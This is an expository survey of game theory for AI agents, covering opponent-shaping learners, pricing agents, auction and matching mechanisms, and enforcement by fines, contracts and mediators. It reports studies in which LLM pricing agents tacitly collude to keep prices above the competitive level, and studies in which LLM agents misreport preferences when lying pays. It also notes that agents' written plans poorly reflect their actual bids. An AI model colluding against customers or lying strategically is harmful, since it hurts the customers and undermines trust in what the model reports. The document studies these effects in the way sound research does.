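An *independent learner* adjusts its own behaviour to raise its own payoff and treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability *p* after the learner cooperates and with probability *q* after it defects. Defecting raises the learner's payoff by 1 immediately and lowers it by 2δ(*p* − *q*) in the next round. Cooperating gives the learner a higher payoff only if *p* − *q* is greater than 1/(2δ), which is 0.625 when δ is 0.8.

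Early in training, a partner's responses are roughly random, so *p* and *q* tend to be too close together for cooperation to benefit the learner. The learner therefore moves towards defection, and so does its partner, which learns in the same way. As each defects more often regardless of what the other did, the gap between *p* and *q* shrinks, so neither meets a reciprocating partner that would have made cooperation worthwhile.

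Foerster and colleagues found this pattern in simulations and proposed Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) to avoid it. An independent learner changes its own settings, θ₁, to raise its expected payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), taking the partner's settings θ₂ as given. A LOLA agent instead raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change it expects the partner to make in its next learning step. That change depends on θ₁, because what the partner learns depends on how the first agent treats it. A LOLA agent can therefore discover that rewarding cooperation now will teach its partner to cooperate more.

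Their payoffs were those of the running table with 3 subtracted from each number. Adding the 3 back gives these averages per round:

| Pair of learners | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and independent | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| LOLA and independent | 1.72 | 1.46 |
| LOLA and LOLA | 1.96 | 1.96 |

An agent does better by switching to LOLA whichever of the two methods its partner uses, so a self-interested agent has reason to switch. In 50 training runs in which the agents could calculate the exact effects of their changes, pairs of LOLA agents played in line with tit for tat 81% of the time. A more elaborate version designed to anticipate a LOLA partner did no better against LOLA than standard LOLA did.

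Most of these experiments made the generous assumption that each agent had direct access to its partner's settings. Foerster and colleagues also tried a game in which two agents, one red and one blue, collect coins. An agent earns a point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they had full access to their partner's settings, and about 60% of the time when they had to estimate those settings from its behaviour.

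LOLA also assumes that the partner is an independent learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022), which proposed a more consistent version, calls LOLA agents "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped.

### Learning who the partner is during the game

More recent work produces cooperation without built-in assumptions about how a partner learns. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with each payoff 1 lower than in the running table. Each network had access to the whole history of the current game, so it could adjust its behaviour during the game without changing its underlying settings. This is called *in-context learning*, and large language models also do it.

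Each network played half of its games against another learning network and half against a simple program that chose each move with probabilities fixed at random in advance. The network received no label identifying its partner's type, so it had to infer the type from the partner's moves. Networks trained on this mixture learned to cooperate with each other.

Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up to see which ones mattered. Networks ended up defecting if they trained only against other learners, or if they trained on the full mixture but received a description of each partner at the start. In the second case, a network already knows its partner and has no need to adapt to the partner's moves during the game, so the partner has less opportunity to influence it.

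The researchers tested this explanation in stages:

1. They trained a network against the random programs alone. It learned to identify each program's strategy during a game and to play the best reply.
2. They froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned *extortion*, which means making it worthwhile for the partner to cooperate more while defecting often enough to keep the larger share.
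3. They set two extorting networks against each other. Each one's pressure on the other made both more cooperative, first within games and then, as training continued, across them.

A network became open to extortion because it adapted to its partner, and cooperation emerged once both networks could extort each other.

The third stage was less reliable with one of the two training methods, a standard one called advantage actor-critic. Pairs of extorting networks first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back to mutual defection, depending on the random starting point. Each game lasted exactly 100 rounds, so perfect reasoners would have defected throughout. Weis and colleagues judged this long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, though a more capable agent might learn to exploit the last round. They suggest the approach could extend to large language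 models, because these also train on varied material and learn in context, but they did not test any.

### AI agents that mirror people

Conditional behaviour can also change the incentives of the people who deal with AI agents. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) models a five-player version of the public goods game described earlier, in which the pool grows by a factor *m*.

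A contributor gets back *m*/5 of its own unit, so it recovers the full unit only if *m* is at least 5. Hintze and Adami replaced some of each player's four neighbours with AI agents and compared three policies. The "people" were 1,024 simulated strategies, which spread or died out over 10,000 generations according to their payoffs.

Under the first policy, the AI agents always contributed. The pool grew, but a player who withheld its unit benefited from the larger pool just as much as one who contributed. Withholding was as profitable as before, and the players did not become more cooperative.

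Under the second policy, each player controlled how often the neighbouring AI agents contributed. Players evolved to make the agents contribute while withholding their own units. *Study asks*, a Michigan State University news article about the research, says this policy "actually made the situation worse". The paper's result is milder, since the policy did not change the value of *m* at which players started to cooperate.

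Under the third policy, the AI agents copied the player. If a share ρ of the four neighbours are AI agents, a player who contributes one unit brings in another 4ρ units from them, and its return becomes *m*(1 + 4ρ)/5. Contributing therefore pays when

*m* ≥ 5/(1 + 4ρ).

With no AI agents, the threshold is 5. It falls to 2.5 when a quarter of the neighbours are AI agents and to about 1.7 when half are. When all are, the threshold is 1 and the dilemma disappears. The simulations matched the formula. The same reasoning applies to the earlier three-player game, where a player who contributes exactly breaks even if one of its two partners copies it.

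The model simplifies reciprocity by having repayment arrive in the same round. Hintze and Adami assume that the agents observe and copy players perfectly, and they acknowledge that real agents would make errors and that human decisions involve more than payoffs. More importantly for self-interested AI agents, the AI agents in the model must copy. An agent that cared only about its own payoff in a single round would rather withhold its unit. So the result supports requiring AI agents to reciprocate, or building them to, but does not show that they would do so out of self-interest.

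### When customers pay for the cooperation

The payoff table counts only the two agents' payoffs. If the agents are rival sellers, cooperating can mean keeping prices high and defecting can mean undercutting the other. The same threat that sustains help between partners can then sustain prices that harm their customers. Economists call this *tacit collusion* when the sellers reach it without an agreement. The usual benchmark is the competitive price, which the sellers would charge if they met only once.

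In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three other economists published a well-known early experiment with learning algorithms. They used Q-learning, in which a program estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation by trial and error. Pairs of these programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without being instructed to. When one cut its price, the other cut its own too, then gradually raised it again.

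Researchers have since disputed how much this shows about real markets. The programs needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that the stability of the high prices depends on the timing of decisions and what each seller can observe. Bichler and colleagues add that later studies found that the results depend on how the programs explore, how researchers tune them and whether the sellers use the same algorithm.

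A firm can use a language model off the shelf, without the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and kept notes for its next turn. It could communicate with its rival only through prices. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion of colluding or of punishing price cuts.

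The researchers compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that long-run profit was important, and the other mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Agents with either prompt knew that lower prices sell more, but the first prompt led to higher prices than the second and to profits close to those of a monopolist that owned both firms.

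In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the prompt that had produced the higher prices. With a production cost of 1, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. Towards the end, the agents charged 1.79 on average, about 22% more than the competitive price.

It is harder to establish whether a fear of retaliation explains these prices. Fish and colleagues rewound the GPT-4 runs to an earlier period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set a new price. Prices rose by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. Replacing the plans with a sentence about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. This is good evidence that such plans affect prices, though only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned a price war.

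The agents' responses to each other were also mild. With the prompt that led to higher prices, a rival's price cut of 1 predicted a cut of about 0.1 in the next period. With the other prompt, the predicted cut was about 0.02. Both responses are in the direction the theory predicts, but neither shows that undercutting would have been unprofitable. When Fish and colleagues paired agents that had different prompts, the one that charged less earned more than its rival.

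Another of their tests fits the theory less well. Repeated-game theory implies that high prices are harder to sustain when sellers are less patient. But when the researchers told both agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price hardly moved, from 1.689 to 1.685. They speculate that mentioning the future made the agents consider it more, and price wars did come up more often in the agents' plans. However, the instruction gave no discount rate, so the theory can't be used to predict how far prices should have fallen. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) concludes that when sellers differ in patience, the less patient one has a stronger incentive to undercut, which makes high prices harder to maintain.

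Other experiments with language models are consistent with the main results of Fish and colleagues. The University at Buffalo (2025) reported that AI assistants selling an identical product adapted their pricing to cooperate and raise profits, even though the researchers had avoided prompts such as "you may cooperate". In an earlier experiment, which *Institutional AI* sets out to replicate, language-model firms chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market between them without communicating directly.

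Bichler and colleagues tested a harsher market, in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller takes every customer. They first paired seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 possible combinations. After ten million periods, prices in 25 of the 28 markets were near the competitive level. When one algorithm, which favours prices whose payoffs are still uncertain, played against itself, prices stayed near the highest allowed. High prices are possible in theory in such a market, but most of these algorithms did not reach them.

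Whether language models kept prices high against each other depended on how the researchers deployed them. Agents kept prices high when they set one price every period after seeing both sellers' actual prices from recent periods. Other agents saw only a summary of past results and chose a range of prices, with a probability for each, to use over the next 25 periods. These agents moved towards the competitive price. The choice of model and an instruction to maximise profit therefore don't determine the outcome on their own. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most.

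When Bichler and colleagues mixed deployments, some markets never settled on a steady price. One agent held its price high while the other learned to charge slightly less and take the customers. The first agent would then briefly cut its price to win some sales before returning to the high price. This pattern can keep both sellers' prices above cost even though they regularly undercut each other, so an investigator looking for stable, matching prices could miss it. Bichler and colleagues conclude that competition authorities need to examine how a firm deploys its pricing agent as well as the model and the prompt.

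## The view that good rules can make lying unprofitable

Repeated dealings give an agent a reason to cooperate only if it expects to meet its partner again or its record will follow it. *Mechanism design* is the attempt to get good behaviour from a single encounter by choosing its rules. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, calls it "game theory run in reverse". A mechanism designer starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested agents will produce it, whereas a game theorist takes the rules as given and works out what agents will do.

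Designing such rules is difficult because the agents know things the designer needs to know. Suppose an operator has one free computing slot and wants it to go to the agent that values it most. If the operator gives the slot to whichever agent claims the highest value, every agent gains by exaggerating. Making the winner pay what it claimed gives every agent a reason to understate instead. Under both rules, honesty helps the operator but leaves the agent worse off than lying would. The designer needs a rule under which an honest agent does at least as well as it would by lying.

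According to Novikov's *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), Leonid Hurwicz founded mechanism design in papers published between 1960 and 1973. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin applied it to automated negotiators in their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994). Ghoroghi explains that they chose the title because the task was to design the rules, not the negotiators. Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen extended mechanism design to computational settings in 2001.

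### What a designer wants from the rules

Rules are *incentive-compatible* if each agent does best by reporting truthfully or acting as asked. Novikov gives the strict version as an inequality. Let θ be what an agent privately knows, θ′ any false report, and F the outcome that the rules select from everyone's reports. Then for every θ, every θ′ and every set of reports by the others,

u(F(θ, others), θ) ≥ u(F(θ′, others), θ),

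where u is the agent's payoff. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, and economists also call such rules *strategy-proof*. A weaker version requires only that honesty pays best on average, given what the agent believes about the others. Ghoroghi warns that rules can meet the weaker standard under one set of beliefs and fail it under another.

Designers usually want two further properties. *Voluntary participation* means no agent ends up worse off than if it had stayed out. *Budget balance* means the participants' payments to one another add up to zero, so no outsider has to put in money.

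The *revelation principle*, from the 1970s, makes the search for good rules much easier. Suppose three agents bid for the slot, the winner pays its own bid, and each agent's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. In equilibrium each agent bids two-thirds of its value, so an agent that values the slot at 9 bids 6. The operator could instead ask each agent for its value and charge the winner two-thirds of the value it reports. Lying under the new rule would have the same effect as changing a bid under the old one, which no agent had a reason to do. Every agent therefore reports its true value, and the same agent wins at the same price as before.

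The same construction works for any rules, however complicated. Whatever agents achieve in equilibrium, they can also achieve under rules where they report their information directly and honesty is an equilibrium. A designer can therefore consider only rules of this kind, since if none of them produces the wanted outcome, no other rules will.

### An auction in which no lie beats the truth

Honesty in that example still depends on beliefs, since two-thirds is the right fraction only if values are spread as the agents assume and the others are honest too. In 1961, the economist William Vickrey analysed the *second-price auction*, which doesn't have this weakness. Agents submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

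Suppose agents A, B and C value the slot at 10, 7 and 4. If all three bid honestly, A wins, pays 7 and gains 3, while B and C get 0. The table shows what each agent gets from every kind of lie when the other two are honest.

| Agent | Bid | Result | Payoff | Payoff from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (value 10) | Above 10 | Wins, pays 7 | 3 | 3 |
| A | Between 7 and 10 | Wins, pays 7 | 3 | 3 |
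| A | Below 7 | Loses | 0 | 3 |
| B (value 7) | Above 10 | Wins, pays 10 | −3 | 0 |
| B | Between 7 and 10 | Loses | 0 | 0 |
| B | Below 7 | Loses | 0 | 0 |
| C (value 4) | Above 10 | Wins, pays 10 | −6 | 0 |
| C | Between 4 and 10 | Loses | 0 | 0 |
| C | Below 4 | Loses | 0 | 0 |

The conclusion holds even if bids tie or other agents lie. Call an agent's value *v* and the highest rival bid *m*. Overbidding makes a difference only if *m* is between *v* and the agent's bid, in which case the agent wins and pays more than the slot is worth to it. Underbidding makes a difference only if *m* is between the agent's bid and *v*, in which case the agent misses a slot it could have won for less than *v*. Any other lie changes neither who wins nor the agent's payoff.

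So no bidder can profit by lying, but many lies cost the liar nothing. A could bid 8 or 50 and still pay 7. C could bid 9, which would raise A's price to 9, and C would still pay nothing.

The agents have to trust the auctioneer, though they need not trust each other or bind themselves beyond paying what they owe. An auctioneer that sees A's bid of 10 could invent a rival bid of 9.99 and collect almost 3 more. The auction therefore still requires a commitment from the auctioneer to follow the rules.

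### Paying for the loss you cause

A pays 7 in this auction because, by winning, it takes a slot worth 7 to B. In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended this idea to what economists now call the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule*. The designer picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each agent for the loss its presence causes the others.

Suppose there are now two slots. A needs both and values the pair at 10. B and C each need one and value it at 7 and 4, as before. B and C should get the slots, because together they value them at 11. Without B, the slots would go to A, and the others would get a total value of 10. With B, the others get only C's 4, so B pays the difference of 6. By the same calculation, C pays 10 minus B's 7, which is 3. B and C each gain 1.

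If C tries to save money by claiming a value of 2, the total for B and C falls to 9. A then gets both slots, and C misses out on its gain of 1. If A claims 12, it wins both slots but pays 11, the value that B and C lose, which is more than the slots are worth to A.

The rule works because its payments make each agent's payoff rise and fall with the group's. An agent gets its own value plus what the others get, minus what they could have had without it. It can't affect that last amount, so it gains only by raising the total, which the rule already maximises when the agent is honest. This makes honesty something close to by-product cooperation.

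### Goals that no rule can meet

Lying is easier to make unprofitable in auctions because agents can pay, and the designer assumes each one cares only about what it gets and what it pays. Suppose instead that nine agents vote, without payments, on which of three software libraries they will all use. Four prefer X, three prefer Y, and two prefer Z but like Y better than X. If everyone votes honestly, X wins with four votes. The two supporters of Z do better by voting for Y, which then wins with five.

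The *Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (1973–1975) shows that if at least three outcomes can win and agents may rank them in any order, the only voting rule that never rewards lying is one that lets a single agent dictate the result. For this reason, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) caution in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that strategy-proofness in a single-item auction is a narrower guarantee than people tend to assume.

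Payments that keep agents honest can require a subsidy or block worthwhile trades. Suppose a seller values its slot at 4 and a buyer values it at 10, and only they know these numbers. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, the buyer pays 4, the value the seller gives up, and the seller receives 10, the value the buyer gets. Both are honest and both gain, but somebody outside has to supply the missing 6. A fixed price of 7 would avoid the subsidy and keep both sides honest, but a buyer that valued the slot at 6 would refuse to trade with this seller, even though both could gain at a price of 5.

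The *Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem* of 1983 shows that this trade-off is unavoidable. When two parties with private values can't be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile, no rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade, voluntary participation and budget balance together. Ghoroghi therefore thinks it is more useful to ask which property to relax and what would be lost. For negotiations over making buildings more energy-efficient, he proposes treating public subsidy as part of the mechanism.

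### Agents the rules did not anticipate

The proof that honesty is best applies only to an agent lying alone. Two agents lying together can do better. In the single-slot auction, A and B could agree that B will bid no more than 4. A would then pay 4 instead of 7 and could give B some of the 3 it saved. B would have no reason to break the agreement, since it could win only by outbidding A's 10. But A might refuse to pay B afterwards, so they may need repeated dealings or a contract between themselves. Unlike the tacit collusion between sellers described earlier, this scheme needs an agreement.

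The two-slot auction is even easier to exploit. If B and C both claim a value of 10, each appears to cause the others no loss, because its partner's claimed 10 equals the 10 that A would have gained. Both get their slots for free, whereas with honest bids they would have paid 6 and 3.

A single agent can get the same result by posing as two. Suppose agent D competes with A for both slots and values the pair at 8. If both bid honestly, A wins them. But if D enters under two names and claims 10 for one slot under each, it gets both slots free, even though A values them more. Software agents are easy to copy, so this could be a serious problem for rules that charge by identity. In the single-slot auction, an extra name gains D nothing and may raise the price it pays.

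An agent may also have goals that the designer left out. In the single-slot auction, C can tell a lie that costs it nothing, and C gains from that lie if it benefits from draining A's budget. If C values each unit that A loses at half a unit of its own gain, raising A's price from 7 to 9 is worth 1 to C, and honesty is no longer C's best strategy.

Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, works out how much of this a payment scheme can withstand when agents are paid for advice. An agent might recommend a supplier because it benefits from the choice, or it might write its report so as to sway whoever grades it. Honest advice still pays best if

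γ > D + 2Lε.

Here γ is how much more the scheme would pay for honest than for dishonest advice if the adviser had no influence on its own grade. D is an upper limit on what the adviser can gain from the decision itself, L is how much its pay can vary with the grade, and ε is how far its report can shift the probabilities of different grades.

If γ is 3, D is 1 and L is 10, an ε of 0.05 makes the right-hand side 2, so honesty is guaranteed. An ε of 0.2 raises it to 5, and honesty is no longer guaranteed. Doubling the payments doesn't restore the guarantee, because γ rises to 6 but the right-hand side rises to 9. Larger payments can outweigh an adviser's interest in the decision, but not too much influence over the grader. Della Penna therefore recommends grading advisers on evidence outside their own reports, such as hidden tests or later audits. This protects a scheme that already rewards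 honesty, but it doesn't solve collusion or false identities.

### Whether language models bid honestly

The theory shows that honesty is an agent's best strategy, but a language-model agent still has to discover this. The protocols these agents now use to deal with each other do not help much. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that Google's Agent2Agent protocol specifies how negotiating agents exchange messages but does not make the negotiation efficient or resistant to manipulation.

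Albayaydh and Zhao ran second-price auctions with two Llama models, 30 with each. Each auction had three bidders, with values such as 40, 65 and 90. The bidder with the highest value won every time. With Llama 4 Scout, the winner bid its true value in all 30 auctions. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it did so only once, and the bids ranged from 75 to 100. They conclude that incentive-compatible rules do not automatically produce honest behaviour.

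That is right, though the contrast between 100% and 3% makes the smaller model look worse than it was. If a bidder values the item at 90 and its nearest rival bids 65, it pays 65 whether it bids 75, 90 or 100, so most of the smaller model's lies cost it nothing. The same lying would cost more if the bidders' values were close together, and an operator that checked only who won would not notice it.

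In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested four older models in auctions with three bidders, whose values were random whole-dollar amounts from $0 to $49. In one version, the bidders submitted sealed bids. In the other, the price rose by 50 cents at a time and each bidder chose whether to stay or leave, without learning when the others left. The same rule determined the winner and the price in both versions. The table shows how far the average bid was from the bidder's value.

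| Model | Sealed bids | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models bid too little on average in the sealed auction, whereas people tend to bid too much. Some bids were $10 to $20 away from the bidder's value. The models' most common written plan, to bid slightly below value to keep a profit margin, suggests why they underbid. That plan makes sense if the winner pays its own bid, but it is pointless in this auction.

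The rising price makes the honest strategy easier to recognise. Suppose an agent values the item at 7 and the price is 5. Leaving now gives it 0, and staying with a plan to leave at 7 gives it at least 0, so it can see that staying is safe without imagining what its rivals might do. In a sealed auction, it would have to compare its possible bids across many possible sets of rival bids.

Changing the prompt also made a difference. Zhu and colleagues measured the average size of the error, ignoring its direction:

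- Telling bidders that their bid determines whether they win, and not what they pay, reduced the error from $3.20 to $1.95.
- Setting out what happens when a bid wins and when it loses, along with the same point about payment, reduced it to $1.29.
- Asking bidders to think about the worst case made no detectable difference overall, although the share of plans that discussed the worst case rose from 2% to 43%.
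- Asking them to predict their rivals' bids increased the error by $0.76, and telling them to be averse to risk increased it by $1.51.

Risk aversion is no reason to bid below value in this auction, so the last instruction only caused mistakes. The two improvements narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance once the researchers corrected for all twenty prompts they had tried.

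The written plans were a poor guide to how well the models bid. After the researchers told the models that their bid affects only whether they win, none of the 600 plans mentioned this, but the bids improved. An operator would learn more from checking an agent's bids against its known values than from reading its explanations.

Zhu and colleagues chose these models because they still made enough mistakes to study. They report that more capable models already bid almost honestly, which left little for better prompts to improve. According to one AI grader, 2.7% of the older models' plans included an explanation of why honest bidding is safe, compared with 45% of plans from a newer group that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

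### Whether they report honestly without payments

Matching markets assign students to schools or job seekers to employers, usually without payments. Despite the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, the rules can still ensure that no applicant gains by lying, because the designer assumes that each applicant cares only about their own placement.

The best-known procedure is *deferred acceptance*. Each applicant submits a ranking and applies to its first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choices. A school can drop an applicant it has kept if one it ranks higher applies later. An applicant loses nothing by applying to its favourite school first, because a rejection does not harm its chances elsewhere.

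Zhu and colleagues also tested this procedure, with four students and four schools. On average, the older models put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. A short passage explaining that rejections only redirect an applicant reduced this to 0.2%.

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) ran a broader test with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested five procedures for matching five applicants with five employers or schools, running 100 trials of every combination of model, preferences and setting. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made profitable lies as easy as possible to find. An agent counted as truthful only if its whole ranking agreed with its real preferences.

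In the two markets with comparable human data, the models were truthful 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, which can't reward lying, compared with about 55% for people. A modified version gives applicants better places overall but sometimes rewards lying. Under that version, the models were truthful less often (87%) and people more often (about 70%).

The models often lied when lying clearly benefited them. Under the *Boston mechanism*, schools make their acceptances final in each round, so an applicant that is rejected by a popular first choice may find its second choice already full. Many agents ranked a safer option higher, and those agents generally got a better place or the same one. When agents chose in a random order, which leaves nothing to gain from lying, 99–100% were truthful. Much of the models' honesty therefore seems to have been a response to the rules rather than a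 fixed habit.

However, incentives don't explain everything the models did. Under the modified version of deferred acceptance, lies often left the liar worse off. Lying never helps under *top trading cycles*, a procedure in which applicants in effect swap their priority at different schools. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash was mostly truthful only 70–90% of the time under this procedure, less often than under the modified version of deferred acceptance, where lying can help. GPT-5.2 was generally more truthful under top trading cycles. It was less truthful when the researchers described the same market as a job market than when they described it as school or nursery admissions.

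Good rules still improved the outcome. Hoshino and colleagues call a match stable if no applicant and school would both prefer each other to the matches they got. Deferred acceptance produced stable matches in at least 86% of trials in every setting, while free negotiation between randomly paired agents produced them in at most 60%. Letting agents choose whom to negotiate with worked better than pairing them randomly, and in a few settings it produced stable matches in nearly every trial, but it was usually less reliable than deferred acceptance.

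Some agents named the procedure or mentioned its dominant strategy, although neither was in the prompt. They may have been recalling textbook results as well as working out their interests, so their honesty under these well-known procedures may not carry over to new rules. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that designers publish explanations of their rules so that future models can learn why honesty is the best strategy.

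## The view that contracts, mediators and penalties can make defection unprofitable

Good auction rules remove the gain from lying, but agents can also cheat through their actions, such as by agreeing to clean up a shared file and then not doing it. A fine, a contract between the agents or a mediator that acts for them can make this unprofitable too, even if the agents meet only once. However, each requires somebody to watch the agents, collect payments or act on their behalf.

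### Fining defectors

In the running table, an agent gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other agent does. If an inspector catches a defection with probability *p* and charges a fine *F*, the defector expects to lose *pF*. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when *pF* ≥ 1, so the fine must be at least 1/*p*. That minimum is 1 if the inspector catches every defection and 4 if it catches one in four. An agent that gets back 0.5 from its own cooperation has only half as much to gain by defecting, so a fine of 2 is enough for it when one defection in four is caught.

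An agent can't lose more than it has, so a cheap scheme with enormous fines and hardly any inspections may not work, even though the formula seems to allow it. If an agent holds only 2 units, a nominal fine of 4 costs it 2, and the inspector must catch at least half of all defections. An agent whose operator can relaunch it under a new name may have nothing to lose. Ghoroghi writes that sanctions work only insofar as agents value what the institution controls.

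Ghoroghi therefore distinguishes punishing violations from making them impossible. In his proposal for buildings, a checker blocks forbidden commands before they reach the equipment, regardless of how much the agent owns or cares about fines. The checker relies on a computer model of the building, which can be wrong because of poor calibration or drifting sensors, so somebody has to audit it and hear complaints when it blocks a legitimate command. Blocking is also better at preventing harmful acts than at producing helpful ones, since a checker can stop an agent from opening a valve but can't make it put effort into cleaning up a file.

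Inspectors make mistakes about innocent agents too. If a cooperator has a probability *f* of being fined by mistake, the fine deters defection only through the difference between the two probabilities, and it must be at least 1/(*p* − *f*). Here are the results when the inspector catches one defection in four:

| Chance of fining a cooperator | Fine needed | Expected fine for a cooperator | Payoff to each if both cooperate |
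|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.125 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Without fines, both agents would defect and get 1 each, whereas mutual cooperation would give each of them 1 more. Unless the fines are returned to the agents, the scheme benefits them only if the inspector is more than twice as likely to fine a defector as a cooperator. If the agents also have to pay for the inspections, then inspections and mistaken fines together must cost each agent less than the 1 it gains from cooperation.

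### A contract that compensates the victim

The two agents could instead sign a contract under which any agent that defects pays the other an amount *t*. If both defect, the payments cancel out. The table becomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | *t*, 3 − *t* |
| **Defect** | 3 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, an agent gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *t* by defecting. Against a defector, it gets *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases when *t* exceeds 1, so it is the dominant strategy. With *t* at 1.5, for example, a lone defector keeps 1.5 of its 3, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

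If the contract deters defection, no one pays compensation. But a court or platform must still be able to establish who defected and collect the payment. If it succeeds only half the time, the compensation *t* must exceed 2. Compensation gives the victim a reason to report a defection, which may reduce the need for inspectors, but it also gives an agent a reason to accuse an honest partner.

The payment must also matter to both agents. Tewolde and colleagues point out that payoffs often can't be transferred, for example when an owner is attached to an object that means little to anyone else. An agent instructed to count only finished tasks might not care whether it loses or receives money.

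### A mediator that acts for both agents

A mediator needs no payments between the agents. It is a third party that each agent may ask to choose on its behalf, and it announces in advance what it will do. In the running table, it can follow a simple plan: cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. Each agent can still make its own choice. Its payoffs are:

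| What the other agent does | Delegate | Defect | Cooperate without delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Defects | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperates without delegating | 3 | 3 | 2 |

If the other agent delegates, delegating leads to mutual cooperation and a payoff of 2, while defecting yields only 1 because the mediator then defects for the other agent. If the other agent defects, the mediator defects too, so delegating and defecting both yield 1. If the other agent cooperates without delegating, the mediator defects, so delegating and defecting both yield 3. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other agent also delegates.

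Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts and mediators can both sustain any outcome that every agent prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. But they add that in these dilemmas, it is still an equilibrium for every agent to defect and reject any contract on offer. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium with a mediator, because an agent that expects its partner to defect gains nothing by delegating.

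A small fee can turn that indifference into a reason not to delegate. If delegating always costs *k*, an agent that delegates while its partner defects gets 1 − *k* instead of 1. If its partner will either delegate or defect, the agent should delegate only when the chance that the partner delegates is greater than *k*. The mediator can avoid this problem by charging only when both agents delegate, and both still gain if the fee is below 1.

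Mistakes have a similar effect. Suppose a free mediator accidentally cooperates for one in ten agents who delegate when their partner doesn't. An agent that delegates then risks getting 0 if its partner defects, so it should delegate only if the chance that its partner will also delegate is more than one in nine. A dishonest mediator is a greater danger because it can act in an agent's name. It could take a bribe to cooperate for one agent while letting the other defect.

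### Who pays to set up the agreement

Someone also has to draft the terms and find a third party to enforce them. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) models a population in which whoever proposes the agreement bears this cost. Its payoffs are those in the running table, each reduced by 1, and adding the 1 back does not affect its conclusions.

A *proposer* pays a set-up cost ε to offer its partner an agreement and cooperates if the partner accepts. A partner that accepts and then defects owes compensation δ. If the partner refuses, the two do not play and each gets 1, the same payoff as from mutual defection. When two proposers meet, only one has to pay, so each pays ε/2 on average.

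The population also contained agents that always cooperate, agents that always defect and refuse agreements, and two kinds of exploiter. *Fake committers* accept an agreement and then defect. *Commitment free-riders* accept and cooperate when another agent proposes an agreement, but never propose one themselves, and defect when there is none. In the simulations, 100 agents tended to copy strategies that earned more.

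A commitment free-rider gets 2 from a proposer at no cost, while the proposer keeps 2 − ε. But two free-riders who meet have no agreement, so they both defect and get 1. In an even mix of the two strategies, a proposer averages 2 − 3ε/4 and a free-rider 1.5, so proposing is better only if

ε < 2/3.

The same comparison with fake committers gives the compensation that proposers need:

δ > 1 + 3ε/4.

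Han and colleagues used these comparisons because, in a large population, they indicate which of two strategies is more likely to replace the other. For instance, if the set-up cost is 0.4, compensation must exceed 1.3. If the proposer collects compensation only half the time, it must exceed 2.6.

In the simulations, the set-up cost mattered more than the compensation. Once the compensation was large enough, raising it further made little difference. When the set-up cost passed its limit, commitment free-riders spread, and then defectors did. This happened even though two proposers would still have been better off with an agreement than with mutual defection.

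Han and colleagues found that proposers can largely solve this problem by dealing only with partners that pay half the cost. The limit on ε then rises from 2/3 to 2, where an agent's half of the cost equals its gain of 1 from cooperation. By the same payoff calculation, the compensation needed falls to 1 + ε/4. Free-riders that refuse to share the cost get no agreement.

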